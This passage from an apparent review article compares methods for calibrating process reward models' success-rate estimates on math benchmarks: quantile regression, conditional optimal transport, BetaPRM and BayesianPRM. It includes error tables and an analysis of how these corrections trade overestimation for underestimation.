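Park and colleagues' own correction retrains a small part of the reward model on 500 MATH training problems. In place of one score, the model predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. For a percentile β, written as a fraction, a measured success rate p and a prediction r, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an equally large underestimate. For prefixes that the model can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when about 10 percent of the success rates fall below the prediction. The prediction is then a lower bound that should hold about nine times in ten.

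Adaptive sampling can need a lower bound on the success rate, such as the 10th percentile, even when the average score is right. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. If the goal is a 99 percent chance of at least one success, the average of 0.5 implies 7 attempts, but 7 attempts give the harder problems only a 52 percent chance. Using the 10th percentile of 0.1 raises the number of attempts to 44, which is enough for the harder problems to reach 99 percent.

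Park and colleagues prove that using the lower bound makes the chance of success at least C(1 − β̃), where C is the target and β̃ is how often the bound fails. With C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, this is about 0.89. The proof assumes unlimited attempts, perfect selection of the right answer, and test problems drawn from the same source as the calibration problems. AIME problems come from a different source.

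### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression predicts only the percentiles chosen before training. It also fits each one separately, so a higher percentile can come out below a lower one. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by learning the whole curve with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible.

For single numbers, this means matching them in order. If the raw scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the success rates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, then 0.7 maps to 0.1, 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.8. Ma and colleagues make the mapping depend on the reward model's hidden state, the numbers it computes from the text, so the same score can map to different success rates on different problems. They use neural networks built so that the curve never falls, and take the average over the curve as the corrected score.

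The table shows the Qwen reward model's ECE before and after each correction. The two papers start from different raw scores, as their earlier figures showed.

| Policy | Quantile regression, MATH500 | Quantile regression, AIME | Optimal transport, MATH | Optimal transport, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.004 | 0.44 → 0.08 | 0.57 → 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.62 → 0.40 |
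| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.13 | 0.68 → 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.77 → 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.77 → 0.42 |

Both corrections reduce the error in every case, including on AIME, although they were trained only on MATH problems. The text evidently contains information about difficulty that the raw scores don't reflect. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the ECE after quantile regression (0.0041) nearly equals the solve rate (0.0042), as would happen if nearly every score were close to zero.

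Ma and colleagues report that optimal transport generally beats quantile regression, but they tested a weaker version of quantile regression than Park and colleagues did. Their version trains one new layer on fixed hidden states, while Park and colleagues also adjust the layers beneath it. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the weaker version has an ECE of 0.43, compared with 0.07 in Park and colleagues' results. Ma and colleagues also score optimal transport by its average prediction and quantile regression by its median, which favors optimal transport on the Brier score. Their MATH figures include the problems used for training, so the AIME figures are the better test.

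### When a correction goes the wrong way

With Math-Shepherd as the reward model, optimal transport increases the AIME error for four of the six policies. The ECE rises from 0.22 to 0.55 for R1-Qwen-7B and from 0.22 to 0.54 for R1-Llama-8B. Quantile regression, the weaker method, increases the error for all six.

Optimal transport reduces ReasonEval's AIME error for five of the six policies, even though ReasonEval is much worse than Math-Shepherd at picking correct answers. This doesn't fit well with Ma and colleagues' claim that a correction can't recover good estimates from a reward model that ranks solutions unreliably.

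The Brier scores suggest a different cause for the two R1 policies. On MATH, Math-Shepherd mostly underestimates their chance of success. Underestimation makes up 69 percent of the squared error for R1-Qwen-7B and 63 percent for R1-Llama-8B. That is about 0.10 in each case, more than three times what rollout noise could add. A correction trained on these problems would learn to raise many scores. On AIME the raw scores were already mostly too high, so raising them increased the error.

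This is clearer evidence of underestimation on an easier benchmark than any of the results for the Qwen reward model. But easier problems alone can't explain the underestimation, because Qwen-2.5-7B solves more of MATH500 than either R1 policy, and underestimation makes up only 24 percent of the squared error for that model on MATH. Math-Shepherd may underestimate the R1 policies because they write in a style it didn't see in training.

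### Training a model to predict its own reliability

BetaPRM learns how reliable its scores are during its original training. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains it to predict how many of 16 rollouts succeed. The parameter κ expresses the model's confidence in its score, and a very high κ means near certainty. If the score is 0.8 but only 8 rollouts succeed, the model assigns that result a probability of 0.6 percent with a very high κ and 3.4 percent with κ = 5, so the loss is smaller with the lower κ. If 13 rollouts succeed, the probabilities are 25 percent and 12 percent, so the loss is smaller with the very high κ. High confidence therefore reduces the loss only where the scores are usually accurate.

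The reliability estimate helps choose answers. Across four base models, BetaPRM raised average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard reward model. This gain reflects both the new training method and a selection rule that penalizes solutions with many uncertain steps.

BetaPRM improved selection but not calibration when Qiao and colleagues trained it themselves. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) over their four benchmarks was 0.286, compared with 0.257 for the standard model. BetaPRM learns from the labelling policy's success rates, so it can be accurate for that policy and still overestimate a weaker policy's chance of success.

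### Lowering scores where an ensemble disagrees

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, attaches several output heads to one language model, and each head produces its own score. A separate network, trained on held-out problems, gives more weight to the heads that best explain the measured successes on similar prefixes. The method then shifts weight toward the lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r / β₂), where r is the head's score and β₂ sets the strength of the correction, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

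Suppose three heads give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weighted average is 0.76. With β₂ = 0.2, the weights become about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the average falls to 0.63.

The size of the downward shift depends on how much the heads disagree, so the method would lower the score of a given prefix by the same amount for a strong policy as for a weak one. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless present the shift as their answer to differences between policies. The final score can never be lower than the lowest head's score, so if all the heads give 0.9, it stays at 0.9 however weak the policy is.

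It still improves calibration on all four benchmarks. ECE falls from 0.32 to 0.21 on MathVision, from 0.29 to 0.20 on MathVerse, from 0.15 to 0.11 on MathVista and from 0.27 to 0.22 on MMStar. Average best-of-16 accuracy rises from 55.0 to 56.5 percent, because reweighting the heads can change how the solutions are ranked.

BayesianPRM needs no rollouts from the policy in use, unlike the corrections by Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. With 500 problems and about 1,280 continuations per problem, fitting a correction to one policy takes roughly 640,000 continuations. Reusing that correction for another policy could make the scores less accurate. Subtracting Llama-3.2-1B's average MATH500 error of about 0.28 from Qwen-2.5-7B's scores, which are about 0.10 too high, would leave them about 0.18 too low. Neither Park and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report how well a correction carries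 over from one policy to another.

### Do lower scores create underestimation?

None of these papers reports underestimation separately, so the underestimation figures in the table are again calculated from the Brier scores. The table shows averages before and after correction, taken over benchmarks for BayesianPRM and over policies for the others.

| Correction | Problems | Squared error from overestimation | Squared error from underestimation |
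|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, Park and colleagues | MATH500 | 0.139 → 0.070 | 0.029 → 0.025 |
| Quantile regression, Park and colleagues | AIME | 0.299 → 0.036 | 0.008 → 0.020 |
| Quantile regression, Ma and colleagues | MATH | 0.231 → 0.125 | 0.007 → 0.048 |
| Optimal transport, Ma and colleagues | MATH | 0.231 → 0.098 | 0.007 → 0.028 |
| Optimal transport, Ma and colleagues | AIME | 0.576 → 0.198 | 0.001 → 0.007 |
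| BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues | Four visual benchmarks | 0.195 → 0.148 | 0.014 → 0.025 |

Underestimation increases in five of the six rows, though always by less than overestimation falls. In Ma and colleagues' quantile regression on MATH, underestimation exceeds the limit for rollout noise (0.031) for four policies. Those four solve 67 to 80 percent of MATH500, while the other two solve 23 and 47 percent. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest on MATH500, the full Brier score is 0.1444 both before and after the correction, which halved overestimation and replaced it with an equal amount of underestimation.

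BayesianPRM shows a similar effect. After correction, underestimation is largest on MathVista, the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks, where it rises from 0.030 to 0.045. These results support the concern that lowering scores can make a reward model underconfident on problems the policy usually solves.

With Park and colleagues' quantile regression, underestimation falls slightly on MATH500 but rises on AIME, mostly for the two R1 policies, from about 0.013 to 0.049 for R1-Llama-8B and to 0.036 for R1-Qwen-7B. The rise may come from using the median as the corrected score. If six in ten similar prefixes have no chance of success and the other four are certain to succeed, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4. The median is correct for the six but underestimates the other four.
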